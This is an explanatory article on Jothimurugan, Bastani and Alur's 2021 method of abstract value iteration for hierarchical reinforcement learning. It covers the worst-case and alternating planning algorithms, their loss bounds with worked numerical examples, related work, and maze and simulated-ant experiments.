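# Abstract value iteration for hierarchical reinforcement learning (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2021)

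## The problem of long tasks and the idea of planning over learned skills

Abstract value iteration is a method for teaching a simulated robot tasks that take many steps. The robot first learns a set of short-range skills through reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. A planning algorithm then computes the order in which to use them. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur proposed the method in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for robots whose positions and movements vary continuously.

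Rajeev Alur came to this work from formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and machines. He supervised Kishor Jothimurugan's doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, where Osbert Bastani is also on the faculty. In his dissertation, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jothimurugan says his background was mainly in formal methods and thanks Bastani for teaching him "a lot about reinforcement learning". The three posted their paper as a preprint in October 2020. A talk titled *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Deep RL* (2020) followed in December at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and the paper appeared in April 2021 at AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics.

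### Why long tasks are hard

The paper's running example is a robot that must drive through a maze of rooms, from a start area in one room to a goal area in another. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing before that. Until an attempt happens to reach the goal, every attempt scores zero, so the robot can't tell from the scores which ways of driving are better. If the goal is several doorways away, random driving may not reach it for a very long time.

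A common fix is to reward the robot for getting closer to the goal. In a maze this can backfire, because the straight line to the goal may run through a wall. The robot can then get stuck at that wall, since every way around it first leads further from the goal. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical RL*, the slides for the conference talk, lists both the amount of exploration and this local optimum as problems that arise even when the robot is simple to steer.

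Writing a better reward by hand is difficult. Jothimurugan points out that for a task with several objectives, the user must balance them all in one number, and must often add memory to the state so that the controller can track which parts it has finished. A poorly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, where the controller collects reward without doing the task.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the problem between a high-level policy, which chooses the next intermediate goal, and a low-level policy, which produces the movements that get there. Training both levels by trial and error improves exploration, but according to the slides, the high level can still get stuck and makes no systematic use of the layout. "Abstract value iteration for hierarchical reinforcement learning" instead proposes building a small model of the high-level problem and planning in it.

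### Decision processes and options

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward R(s, a), a discount factor γ and a distribution over starting states. In the maze, a state is the robot's position and heading (x, y, θ), and an action is a speed and a steering angle, so there are infinitely many states and actions. The process is called "Markov" because the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the robot reached that state.

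A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value at a state is the expected sum of the rewards that follow, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, a number below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps contributes about 0.37 to the value, so a short route to a goal has a higher value than a long route to the same goal.

Value iteration finds the best policy when there are few enough states to list in a table. It starts by giving every state a value of zero. It then repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest total that any action gives, where the total is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. Once the values converge, the best policy takes the action with the highest total in each state.

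An option is the formal version of a skill. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the idea in 1999. It is a triple (π, I, β), where π is a policy, I is the set of states in which the option may start, and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. "Drive to the next doorway" would be one. Options take varying numbers of steps, so the discount has to go inside the transition model:

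T(s, o, s′) = Σ γᵗ · P(option o, started in s, stops in s′ after t steps)

The sum runs over all durations t. (With continuous states, P is a probability density.) An option that always reaches its doorway in 20 steps gets a weight of 0.82 at γ = 0.99, and one that needs 60 steps gets 0.55. If R(s, o) is the discounted reward that the option picks up on the way, the best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation over options:

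V(s) = max over o of ( R(s, o) + ∫ T(s, o, s′) V(s′) ds′ )

There is no separate γ in front of the integral because T already contains it. Value iteration can in principle solve this equation just as it solves the ordinary one, but V is a function on a continuous space, so it can't be stored in a table and would have to be approximated, for example with a neural network. The main technical purpose of the paper's framework is to avoid this approximation.

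### From marked regions to a small planning problem

The user first marks a finite number of subgoal regions, each a set of states. In the maze, these are the doorways and the start and goal areas. The regions must not overlap, but they can leave most of the space uncovered. The user may also list edges, which are pairs of regions the robot should learn to travel between. Without this list, every pair counts as an edge, so the robot has to learn many more skills. Nine regions would require 64, because each of the eight regions other than the goal needs one skill for each of the other eight regions.

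Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains one option per edge. The option may start anywhere in its own region and stops as soon as the robot enters any other region, including a wrong one. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur call such an option a subgoal transition. Learning each one is a short task with a nearby target, which trial and error handles well.

The remaining planning problem, known in the paper as an abstract decision process (ADP), has the regions as its states and the options as its actions. Both sets are finite, so value iteration can run on a table again, even though the robot moves in a continuous space. In the example, the plan visits the regions in the order 3, 1, 4, 7, 9. To carry it out, the robot runs the option that the plan assigns to its current region until it enters another region, then switches to that region's option.

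Having to supply the regions is a burden on the user. Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that people who know the domain can often choose good ones, and that many algorithms of the time required more from users, such as a complete high-level plan. They also tried placing regions at random.

The framework also assumes that the simulator can start the robot in any state and try any action from there. Training the option from region 4 to region 7 requires many attempts that begin in region 4, before the robot can reliably get there. This is easy in simulation, but with a physical robot somebody would have to carry it there each time. The method therefore suits the paper's setting, in which engineers train a policy in simulation and then install it on hardware.

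### Why the small problem may mislead a planner

The ADP is often not an MDP, so ordinary value iteration on it is not enough. Suppose the robot cannot drive backwards. If it stands in doorway 4 facing right, towards region 7, the trip to 7 is easy, but if it faces left, it must first turn around, and the trip takes much longer. The ADP has a single state for both situations, so the option from region 4 to region 7 has no single transition probability.

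In a made-up example, the trip takes 20 steps if the robot starts facing right and 60 if it starts facing left, so the discounted weights are 0.82 and 0.55. If training starts equally often from each heading, the table's estimate is the average, about 0.68. A planner using the table would therefore prefer a detour with a weight of 0.75 from either heading. But if the preceding option always leaves the robot facing right, the direct trip is better, because its weight is then 0.82.

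Giving each heading its own region would require infinitely many regions, because heading is a real number, and the table would no longer be finite. Grouping headings into eight sectors per doorway could turn each edge into as many as 64, and headings would still differ within a sector. Position matters too, since a robot near the edge of a doorway is more likely to hit the wall than one in the middle. The ADP is Markov only if every option has exactly the same transition probabilities and rewards from every state in a region, which is unlikely for a trained skill in a continuous space.

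The invented example also suggests that the missing information is where the robot came from. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) later used this information in a remedy, letting the abstract model's transition probabilities depend on the previous abstract state as well as the current one. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur kept the simpler table and changed the planning instead. Of their two algorithms, R-AVI plans for the worst state in each region, while A-AVI keeps re-estimating the table from the states the robot visits.

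### Earlier work on abstract planning

Researchers were planning over simplified models before 2020. In *Planning with Abstract Markov Decision Processes*, Gopalan, desJardins and colleagues (2017) stacked several such models, each an MDP with its own states, actions and rewards. Their method planned from the top down and only for the subgoals that the task needed. In the Taxi problem, a standard test in which a cab must fetch and deliver a passenger, it used 3% of the value updates that an older hierarchical method needed. However, the designer had to write down the abstract transition probabilities and rewards. Gopalan and colleagues knew that these could be wrong and stated that the resulting error could be bounded, but they left learning them to future work.

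That work came from an overlapping group. *Planning with Abstract Learned Models While Learning Transferable Subtasks* (Winder, Milani and colleagues, 2019) estimates the abstract transitions and rewards from experience while the agent plans with them, and replans when a subtask fails. It still treats every subtask as a complete MDP that can be solved on its own, and it covers only symbolic problems, in which a list of features describes each state. Jothimurugan and colleagues object that this approach assumes the Markov condition holds at the abstract level and works only with finitely many states.

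Jothimurugan and colleagues regard a third paper, *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020), as the closest to their own. Abel and colleagues asked how much value an agent must lose if it can see only abstract states and act only through options. Their abstract states divide up the entire space, for instance into rooms, and an option runs until the agent leaves the abstract state it started in. They proved that the loss stays small if each abstract state has at least one option that closely resembles the best possible one, in any of four precise senses. This result directly addresses the mismatch between abstract and concrete states, but only for finite MDPs. Two of the four bounds grow with the number of concrete states, so they give no guarantee in a continuous space. Jothimurugan and colleagues add that the accompanying algorithm still plans over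 the concrete states and so scales badly.

The 2021 paper thus combined three things that had existed separately: a learned abstract model, continuous states and actions, and planning that allows for the Markov condition to fail. It simplifies the older work a little when it groups Gopalan's method with those "typically restricted to finite state and action spaces", because Gopalan and colleagues had run theirs on a small wheeled robot whose lowest level worked with continuous variables. However, they lacked a way to learn the upper levels.

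### SpectRL, the authors' earlier language for tasks

The same three authors had already attacked long tasks from another side. At NeurIPS in 2019 they presented SpectRL, a language in which a user describes a task so that software can generate the reward. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives it four constructs. "Achieve b" asks the robot to reach some state in which condition b holds. "φ ensuring b" asks it to carry out task φ while b holds throughout. "φ₁; φ₂" means first one task and then the other, and "φ₁ or φ₂" accepts either. A drone that must fly to a point q, take a photograph there and return to its owner at p, without hitting a building O or draining its battery, would get this specification:

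achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)

The sequence is awkward for ordinary reinforcement learning because the right movement at a given spot depends on whether the drone has already been to q. SpectRL therefore compiles the specification into a task monitor, a small automaton that tracks which parts of the task are complete. The controller receives both the monitor's state and the drone's, so its choice of movement can depend on whether the drone has visited q.

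The monitor also produces the reward. For this task it tracks four numbers: how close the drone was to q when the monitor counted q as reached, how close it was to p at the end, the smallest distance to the building so far and the lowest fuel level so far. The reward for a completed run is the minimum of the four, which is positive only if the run met every requirement. An unfinished run gets a partial reward, which is higher if it completed more stages and is nearer to the next one. This partial reward is always lower than that of any completed run, so the shaping never reverses the order of two runs that the unshaped reward ranks differently. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the language on seven tasks for a simulated point robot, the longest with five targets in a fixed order. Four out of five training runs came close to a 100% success rate on the two longest tasks, and all runs did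 on the other five.

A SpectRL user specifies the order of the subgoals, or a choice between several orders, in which case the learning algorithm must choose between them without using planning to compare them. With abstract value iteration, the user only marks places and the planner finds the order, but the task has to be expressed as an ordinary reward. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, published later in 2021 by the same researchers, combines the two ideas. Its algorithm, DiRL, turns a SpectRL specification into a graph of subtasks and plans over that graph.

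## What the authors proved about worst-case planning

Robust abstract value iteration, or R-AVI, plans as if the robot always entered each region in that region's least favourable state. Jothimurugan and colleagues designed it more for analysis than for practical use. Because the planner uses worst cases rather than averages, they could prove a limit on how much worse its plan is than the best one.

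### Planning with lowest and highest values

Write s̃ for a subgoal region and s for a single state inside it. Let T(s, o, s̃′) be the discounted probability that option o, if it starts in s, stops anywhere in region s̃′. Because this number varies with s, R-AVI keeps two numbers for each combination of region, option and destination:

T_inf(s̃, o, s̃′) = the lowest T(s, o, s̃′) over all states s in s̃

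T_sup(s̃, o, s̃′) = the highest T(s, o, s̃′) over all states s in s̃

R_inf(s̃, o) and R_sup(s̃, o) are likewise the lowest and highest discounted reward that the option collects on the way. (Strictly, these are infima and suprema, because a continuous region need not contain a state that attains the extreme.) Value iteration then runs twice, once on each set of numbers:

V_inf(s̃) = max over o of ( R_inf(s̃, o) + Σ T_inf(s̃, o, s̃′) · V_inf(s̃′) )

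V_sup(s̃) = max over o of ( R_sup(s̃, o) + Σ T_sup(s̃, o, s̃′) · V_sup(s̃′) )

The sums run over all regions s̃′, so both calculations fit in a table. Only V_inf determines the plan, in which the robot runs the option with the best lower value in each region; V_sup is used in the proof. In the doorway example, the direct trip had a weight of 0.82 or 0.55 depending on the heading. R-AVI uses 0.55 and so chooses the detour, which has a weight of 0.75, even if the robot always arrives facing the right way.

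The lower value can be lower than any single starting state would justify. Suppose an option always takes 5 steps, and leads to region A from half of its starting states and to region B from the other half. The lowest probability of reaching A from any starting state is zero, and so is the lowest probability of reaching B. R-AVI then treats the option as leading nowhere, although the robot always arrives at one of the two.

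Givan, Leach and Dean had already published a version of value iteration with upper and lower bounds in 2000, but it covered only finite MDPs and did not include options.

### The bound on the loss

Two gaps measure how far the small problem is from being an MDP. ε_T is the largest difference between T_sup and T_inf over all regions, options and destinations, and ε_R is the largest difference between R_sup and R_inf. If both are zero, the starting state within a region makes no difference.

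Let |S̃| be the number of regions. Theorem 3.2 requires that |S̃|ε_T is less than 1 − γ. R-AVI then converges, and the expected value of its plan is below that of the best plan with the same options by at most

((1−γ)ε_R + |S̃|ε_T) / ((1−γ)(1−γ−|S̃|ε_T))

The best plan in this comparison can choose each option based on the exact state, including the robot's heading. The bound depends on the number of regions, not the number of concrete states, so it stays finite in a continuous space, unlike two of the four bounds that Abel and colleagues had proved.

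The proof first shows that the updates converge. Every option takes at least one step and stops in only one region, so from any given state its discounted probabilities add up to at most γ. The lowest probabilities therefore also add up to at most γ. Each highest probability exceeds the matching lowest one by at most ε_T, and there are |S̃| of them, so they add up to at most γ + |S̃|ε_T. If this bound is below 1, every update shrinks the difference between any two value tables by at least that factor, and repeated updating converges to a single answer. Without this condition, the lower table still converges, but the upper values may grow without limit. For the option that leads to A or B, at γ = 0.95, the two highest probabilities are 0.77 each and add up to 1.55.

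For every state s in s̃, the best value achievable with the options lies between V_inf(s̃) and V_sup(s̃). This ordering holds initially if all values start at zero, and each update preserves it because V_inf is always computed from the smaller numbers and V_sup from the larger ones. A similar argument shows that R-AVI's plan earns at least V_inf(s̃) from every state in s̃, so it falls short of the best achievable value by at most V_sup(s̃) − V_inf(s̃).

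It remains to bound the width of that bracket. A single update adds at most ε_R through the rewards. It adds at most |S̃|ε_T/(1−γ) through the transitions, because rewards are at most 1 per step and so no achievable value exceeds 1/(1−γ). It also carries over the previous width, multiplied by at most γ + |S̃|ε_T. Summing the resulting geometric series gives

(ε_R + |S̃|ε_T/(1−γ)) / (1−γ−|S̃|ε_T)

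which is the bound of the theorem in another form.

### Comparison with the best policy of any kind

Theorem 3.2 compares two plans that must both use the given options, so it doesn't establish whether those options are good. Theorem 3.4 gives the same bound against the best possible policy, including policies that ignore the regions. It requires the robot's moves to be deterministic and the only reward to be a 1 for entering the goal region, where the robot then stays. The regions must also satisfy the bottleneck condition, which means that every path from the start region to the goal region can be split into moves between linked regions. Finally, the option for each edge must be ideal, meaning that it is the policy that reaches the target region fastest from the most favourable starting state.

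If the best path reaches the goal in t steps, its value is γᵗ⁻¹, because the reward comes with the last step. This path can be divided into pieces where it passes from one region to the next. If a piece takes n steps, the ideal option for that edge needs at most n steps from its best starting state, so its T_sup is at least γⁿ. Combining these bounds with the reward on the last step shows that V_sup of the start region is at least γᵗ⁻¹. V_sup is therefore at least the value of the best policy of any kind, and the rest of the earlier proof applies unchanged. V_sup may exceed what any policy can achieve, because it lets each option begin in its own best starting state, regardless of where the previous option ended.

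The bottleneck condition depends on both the regions and the list of edges. If the user supplies no list, any path satisfies the condition, because any two regions it visits in turn are linked. But the options to learn may then include one straight from the start to the goal, which is the original long task. The condition restricts which paths qualify once the user allows edges only between neighbouring regions.

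### The bound with numbers put in

Jothimurugan and colleagues give no numerical example of the bound, so this one is made up. It has γ = 0.95, the discount factor they used to train a simulated ant robot, and nine regions, as in the maze. Suppose the best plan must use an option that takes 50 steps from one starting state in its region and 51 from another, and that no other option has a larger gap.

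The discounted weights for 50 and 51 steps are 0.0769 and 0.0731, so ε_T is about 0.0038. The condition holds because nine times this is 0.035, which is below 1 − γ = 0.05. Even with ε_R set to zero, the bound permits a loss of about 45. A plan that contains a 50-step option can earn at most 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.08, so a plan that never reached the goal would also satisfy the bound. With 20 and 21 steps, ε_T is 0.018 and nine times that is 0.16, so the condition fails.

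The bound is not useful here for any other number of steps either. If the option takes n steps from its best starting state and at least one more from another, ε_T is at least γⁿ(1−γ). The permitted loss is then at least |S̃|γⁿ/(1−γ), while the best achievable value is at most γⁿ⁻¹. The permitted loss is therefore at least |S̃|γ/(1−γ) times the best achievable value, and this factor is 171 for these numbers. So in the deterministic setting of Theorem 3.4, the bound can guarantee something at this discount factor only if every option on the best route takes the same number of steps from every state in its region.

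R-AVI's plan can be much closer to optimal than the bound guarantees. Suppose the best route consists of four options, each of which always reaches its target and takes at most one step longer from its worst starting state than from its best. The worst-case total is then at most four steps longer than the optimum. With a discount factor of 0.95, V_inf is therefore at least 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the best achievable value. R-AVI's plan always achieves at least V_inf, so it loses at most 19% of that best value.

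The theorem's bound is so much weaker because its proof makes three coarse estimates. It allows an error of ε_T at all nine destinations, although a deterministic option reaches only one from each state. It allows values of up to 1/(1−γ) = 20, although the maximum here is 1. It also discounts the future by only γ per option, as if each option took a single step. Mann, Mannor and Precup (2015), in *Approximate Value Iteration with Temporally Extended Actions*, had already shown how to improve on the third. If every option lasts at least d steps, the effective discount per option is γᵈ, which at d = 50 is 0.08 instead of 0.95.

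Mann and colleagues also analyzed a planner that stores values only for a finite set of landmark states. Their options may stop anywhere within a small distance of a landmark, which creates the same problem as the differing states in a region. They dealt with this by assuming that the best achievable value drops only gradually around each landmark, so the error shrinks as the allowed distance shrinks.

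Jothimurugan and colleagues draw two rules from the 2021 theorems about where to put the regions. An option should have similar rewards and discounted probabilities from every state in its region, and the regions should be bottlenecks. Small doorways fit both rules, while a region that fills a whole room breaks the first. Cutting regions into smaller ones also increases their number, so it doesn't always reduce |S̃|ε_T. If the user cuts every region in two, |S̃|ε_T falls only if ε_T drops by more than half.

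### Exact worst cases and sampled ones

The theorems assume that the lowest and highest values and the ideal options are known exactly. In practice, only a simulator is available, and it can be run from one starting state at a time. Jothimurugan and colleagues acknowledge that computing the lowest and highest values may be intractable and suggest approximating them by sampling.

Sampling usually makes an option look more reliable than it is, because the worst case in a sample is usually milder than the true worst case. Suppose the robot gets caught on the door frame and never reaches the next region if it starts in a certain thousandth of the doorway's area. A random sample of 200 starting states has an 82% chance of missing that area. The planner would then rely on an option whose true T_inf is zero, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Knowing the exact value would not help much, since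 R-AVI would then reject an option that works from 99.9% of the doorway.

In the slides for their conference talk, Jothimurugan and colleagues add that training options to work well in the worst case is harder, and that it is unnecessary because an option only has to work from the states the robot visits when it carries out the plan. Their practical algorithm, A-AVI, is based on this observation and does not have the guarantee.

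### Options that run until they stop

The bound in Theorem 3.2 also leaves out any reward lost by not switching options partway. Both R-AVI's plan and the plan it is compared with run each option until the robot enters another region, even if the robot slips on the way and ends up where a different option would be better.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split this kind of performance loss into two parts. They do not cite the 2021 paper, but they study the same kind of two-level arrangement, among others. Execution loss arises when a trained agent runs each skill to completion although it could reconsider at every step. Policy loss arises during training, when a high-level policy trained on the assumption that skills run to completion learns choices that are wrong for an agent that can reconsider. By their account, Sutton, Precup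 and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, identified execution loss but overlooked policy loss.

In their example, an agent walks around a large obstacle on a grid and loses one point per step. The high-level policy picks a subgoal five squares away, and a skill takes the agent there. On the left-hand route, one square has a 50% chance of throwing the agent forward, just past its first subgoal. If the agent must complete each skill, it walks back to the subgoal after being thrown past it, so it always needs 12 steps, for a return of −12. If it may pick a new subgoal at every step, it walks straight on instead, which saves two steps half of the time and raises the average return to −11.

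The right-hand route takes 14 steps to walk, but a square near its start has a 50% chance of carrying the agent the whole length of the corridor. An agent that can reconsider before completing a skill steps off this square and back on until the jump happens, and reaches the goal in 8 steps on average. If the agent must complete its skills, the same high-level policy returns −14 whether or not the jump happens, because after a jump the agent has to walk all the way back to the subgoal it overshot. Training for completed skills therefore favours the left-hand route. Execution loss accounts for one of the four points between −12 and −8, and policy loss accounts for the other three.

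Liu and Jing also found both losses with learned skills. They tested an agent with eight options in a simulated grid of four rooms, where each intended move had a one-in-three chance of being replaced by a random one. The agent took 28.9 steps on average when it completed its skills and 23.4 when it reconsidered at every step. An agent that had also trained to reconsider at every step took 16.8.

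R-AVI has no direct way to make such savings. Its options can start only inside their own regions, and its table holds no values for the space between two doorways, so it can't compare the current option with another one partway through.

Under the conditions of Theorem 3.4, the agent also gains nothing by interrupting an option. With deterministic moves, an option's path is fixed from the moment it starts, so no accident along the way can make a different option better, and the best choice at the start remains the best. In the grid without the random jump, the left-hand route takes 12 steps whether or not the agent reconsiders. Determinism alone would not be enough, because a robot on its way to a badly placed region could still save steps by turning off early. The bottleneck condition excludes this case because the best path then runs through linked regions anyway. For a robot whose wheels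 slip, only Theorem 3.2 applies, and it does not limit how much the agent can lose by finishing every option.

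## The practical algorithm and its experiments

Alternating abstract value iteration, or A-AVI, replaces R-AVI's worst cases with averages over the states in which the robot begins each option. Those states depend on the plan, and the plan depends on the averages, so the algorithm alternates between updating the plan and updating the averages. Jothimurugan and colleagues used it for nearly all their experiments.

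### One round of the algorithm

For each region, A-AVI keeps a distribution D of starting states. In the room mazes, each D at first covers only a small square in the centre of its region.

A round begins with training. For the edge from region s̃ to region s̃′, the simulator starts the robot in a state drawn from D and ends the attempt as soon as the robot enters any other region. In the formal version, the robot earns a reward of 1 for entering s̃′ and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, its reward was the negative distance to the centre of the target region. This reward can trap a robot behind a wall on a long trip, but two doorways of the same room usually have no wall between them.

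The algorithm then runs the trained options from states drawn from D and averages the results:

T_D(s̃, o, s̃′) = the average of T(s, o, s̃′) over starting states s drawn from D in s̃

R_D(s̃, o) is the average reward in the same sense. Ordinary value iteration on these two tables gives a plan.

Finally, the robot carries out the plan, and the states in which it enters each region form a new distribution D̄. The algorithm mixes this into the old one, with a weight α between 0 and 1, and starts the next round:

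D ← (1 − α) · D + α · D̄

The mixing step comes from dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011 for imitation learning, where a learner also has to train on the states its own behaviour leads to. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the step as a heuristic that helps A-AVI converge.

In an example from the paper's conference slides, a robot can drive straight to region 4 from one part of region 1, but would hit a wall from another part. R-AVI needs an option that works from both parts. If the robot always enters region 1 where the path is clear, A-AVI can use an option that just drives straight.

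### An example with numbers

Suppose an option takes the robot to the next doorway 90% of the time when the robot starts in the centre of its region, but only 20% of the time when it starts against the wall. Another route from the same region succeeds 60% of the time from either place. All trips take equally long, so discounting makes no difference. While D contains only central starts, the first route's estimated success rate is 90%, so the planner chooses it.

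When the robot carries out this plan, it always arrives against the wall. With α = 0.45, the updated D has 55% of its starts in the centre and 45% at the wall. If the option stays the same, its estimate falls to 0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 58.5%, and the planner switches to the other route.

The new estimate is still far above the 20% the robot would achieve, because more than half of D consists of central starts that no longer occur. With α = 0.4 the estimate would be 62%, and the planner would keep the bad route for another round. A second update would raise the share of wall starts to 64% and lower the estimate to about 45%.

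A-AVI retrains the option before it estimates the success rate again. If training on the new mixture raises the success rate at the wall to 70% and leaves the rate in the centre at 90%, the average is 81% and the first route stays in the plan, which is the right choice because 70% is better than 60%. The alternation can therefore fix a bad plan by changing the route or by improving the skill.

The algorithm can also fail to converge, because a new plan may bring the robot into later regions at different places, which changes the averages there and perhaps the plan again. The published pseudocode doesn't specify which states to add for a region that the current plan never enters. If the algorithm adds none, the planner can return to a dropped route only if further training from the old start states improves it, or if the other routes get worse.

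### The test environments

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested A-AVI in two mazes of square rooms, 9-Rooms and 16-Rooms, and on three tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In the mazes, the state is only a position (x, y), and an action is a speed and a direction. The robot can immediately move in any direction, so it can't face the wrong way in a doorway, as it can in the paper's running example. Only its position within the doorway can make an option easier or harder.

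The options in the mazes are neural networks with two hidden layers of 30 neurons each. They learn through augmented random search (ARS), which makes random changes to a network's weights, measures the reward after each change and moves the weights towards the changes that worked best. Each option received 300 iterations of ARS per round, with 30 random changes per iteration. ARS also tries the opposite of each change, so each option made at least 18,000 short attempts per round.

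The ant is a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints, simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In AntMaze it walks through a U-shaped corridor. In AntPush a movable block stands between the ant and its goal. Walking straight ahead pushes the block into the ant's path, so the ant has to go around to the left and push the block aside from there. In AntFall the ant must push a block into a chasm to cross it.

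Here the options learned through TD3, which trains one network to choose actions and two others to estimate how good those actions are. Each option trained for 100,000 simulator steps per round and kept both its networks and its stored experience between rounds. AntFall has five regions along the route, which take at least four options to connect, so every round needed at least 400,000 steps.

AntMaze has four regions: the start, the two turns and the goal. The regions in AntMaze and AntFall lie along a single route, so the planner has little to decide, while AntPush has three possible paths. The ant tasks therefore mainly test whether short-range skills work in sequence, and the room mazes are the harder test of planning.

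In the ant tasks, a region is a small rectangle that contains the centre of the ant's body. The ant's leg positions, its speed and the location of the block can all vary within a region. The block's location is especially important because an option for crossing the chasm is useless if the block is still on the near side. Averages over the states that the ant reaches take this into account, because the ant normally arrives at the crossing after pushing the block. But an option that starts after the push must also train with the block already in place, so the simulator has to be able to set up the whole scene, including the block. Jothimurugan and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments and not on a physical robot.

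### HIRO and the value of the regions

The paper presents its results as learning curves, which plot the probability of reaching the goal against the number of simulator steps, averaged over ten runs. It does not include a table of final success rates. Jothimurugan and colleagues report that A-AVI substantially outperformed all the other methods in 9-Rooms, 16-Rooms and AntFall, but they do not claim such a lead in AntMaze or AntPush.

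The main outside comparison was with HIRO, which Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) developed in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* and tested on the same three ant tasks. HIRO has two levels that both learn by trial and error. At fixed intervals, the upper level sets a goal for how the position of the ant's body and limbs should change. The lower level receives more reward the closer it comes to that goal, and the upper level receives the reward from the task.

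Both levels of HIRO learn from stored experience, but the upper level's records can become misleading as the lower level improves. For example, the ant might fall over early in training when the upper level sets a goal of moving two metres forward, but the same goal would have a different result after more training. HIRO therefore replaces the recorded goal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current lower level most likely to repeat the recorded movements. The candidates are the original goal, the change that the ant actually achieved, and eight random variations on that change.

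With 10 million simulator steps, Nachum and colleagues' HIRO reached success rates of 99% in AntMaze, 92% in AntPush and 66% in AntFall, averaged over the best policy from each of ten runs. A single non-hierarchical policy made almost no progress. A-AVI's clearest lead on the ant tasks was in AntFall, probably because it was the only one of the three where HIRO had left much room for improvement.

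HIRO did much worse than A-AVI in the room mazes. Its reward there was the negative distance to the final goal, and Jothimurugan and colleagues explain that it got stuck in a local optimum because it had no information about the layout. A-AVI had much of this information because the user had marked every doorway and listed which ones were adjacent. The comparison shows that the regions, links and planner together help a lot in a maze, but it does not show how much of the advantage comes from the planner.

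*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025), notes that a suitable hierarchy from an expert can speed up learning, while an agent that has to discover its own needs more computation and sometimes more experience. HIRO has to find useful goals during training, so its learning curve includes that effort, whereas A-AVI's curve leaves out the work of the person who drew the regions.

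Choosing the regions at random removes most of this work. To test this, Jothimurugan and colleagues scattered 20 small squares over the 9-Rooms maze and 25 over 16-Rooms, linking each square to its seven nearest neighbours. The idea comes from probabilistic road maps, a robot motion planning technique that connects randomly chosen points into a network of routes. A-AVI still did much better than HIRO in both mazes, so it did not depend on anyone knowing where the doorways were.

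Random placement required many skills, up to 140 in 9-Rooms and 175 in 16-Rooms. Some of the nearest neighbours must lie behind a wall, and training on those links is largely wasted, although the planner can avoid them afterwards. The method needed many simulator steps but finished quickly because the skills trained in parallel. Random placement is also easiest in a flat maze, where the state is just a position. Jothimurugan and colleagues did not try it on the ant, where a random square doesn't specify where the block should be.

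### Comparisons with SpectRL and with a single round

The paper compares A-AVI with SpectRL, the same researchers' 2019 task language, only in the room mazes. SpectRL's specification gave it a choice of two sequences of subgoals leading to the goal, so it started with more information about routes than A-AVI did. It still had lower success rates because it sometimes took the wrong route. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute this to SpectRL's use of a greedy heuristic to choose between routes, without computing which is best overall.

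The comparison with SpectRL is better evidence for planning than the comparison with HIRO, because A-AVI and SpectRL were both given the subgoal locations. But SpectRL also trains its controllers differently, so the difference in results may not be due to planning alone. Comparing A-AVI with a version that chose greedily among the same options would have isolated the effect of planning.

The third comparison was with A-AVI limited to one round, which trains the options, estimates the averages and plans once, but never updates D. Jothimurugan and colleagues regard this version as extending the earlier work by Gopalan and Winder to learned models and continuous states. The one-round version performed poorly, and they observed that the robot often got stuck at walls on the edge of a region, in states that D rarely contained.

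The result shows that options trained only from the original starts are unreliable in use. Those starts came from a small square in the centre of each region, so failures at the edges were to be expected. Training from the entire region might have prevented some of these failures without any alternation, but the paper includes no such test. A robot stuck at a wall is also mainly a sign of a poorly trained option. The improvement from further rounds may therefore have come more from retraining the options than from choosing better routes.

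### Small regions and bottlenecks

Jothimurugan and colleagues tested their two rules for placing regions (similar starting states and bottlenecks) by running A-AVI in the room mazes with three sets of regions. The first set was the doorways, which fit both rules. The second was squares of the same size in the centres of the rooms, which are not bottlenecks because the robot can walk around them. The third was entire rooms, much like the abstract states that Abel and colleagues used.

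The robot earned the highest discounted reward in both mazes when the subgoal regions were doorways, and did badly when they were full rooms. With room centres, it learned quickly but levelled off at a lower reward than with doorways. The reward depends on both whether and how fast the robot reaches the goal. A separate plot shows that with room centres it reached the goal with a probability of about 1, so the reward was lower only because the robot took longer, as it could not cut diagonally from one doorway to another.

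In a made-up square room 10 units wide, with doorways in the middle of two adjoining walls, the straight line between the doorways is about 7.1 units long, while the path through the centre of the room is 10. A robot that takes this detour therefore travels about 40% further than necessary.

Jothimurugan and colleagues concluded that small regions are crucial and that bottlenecks are of secondary importance. This helps users, since drawing small regions is easier than finding places every route must pass through. The experiment supports the theory's practical advice but doesn't test the numerical bound, which applies only to R-AVI.

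### Reusing skills after the maze changes

A robot that learns separate options can still use them when its original plan fails. In 9-Rooms-Obstacle, Jothimurugan and colleagues put an obstacle in the middle room. The original plan, 3, 1, 4, 7, 9, no longer worked because the option from region 4 to region 7 made the robot hit the obstacle. They kept all the options from the original maze and used R-AVI to compute a new plan, 3, 1, 2, 5, 8, 9, which avoided the blocked link and reached the goal with high probability.

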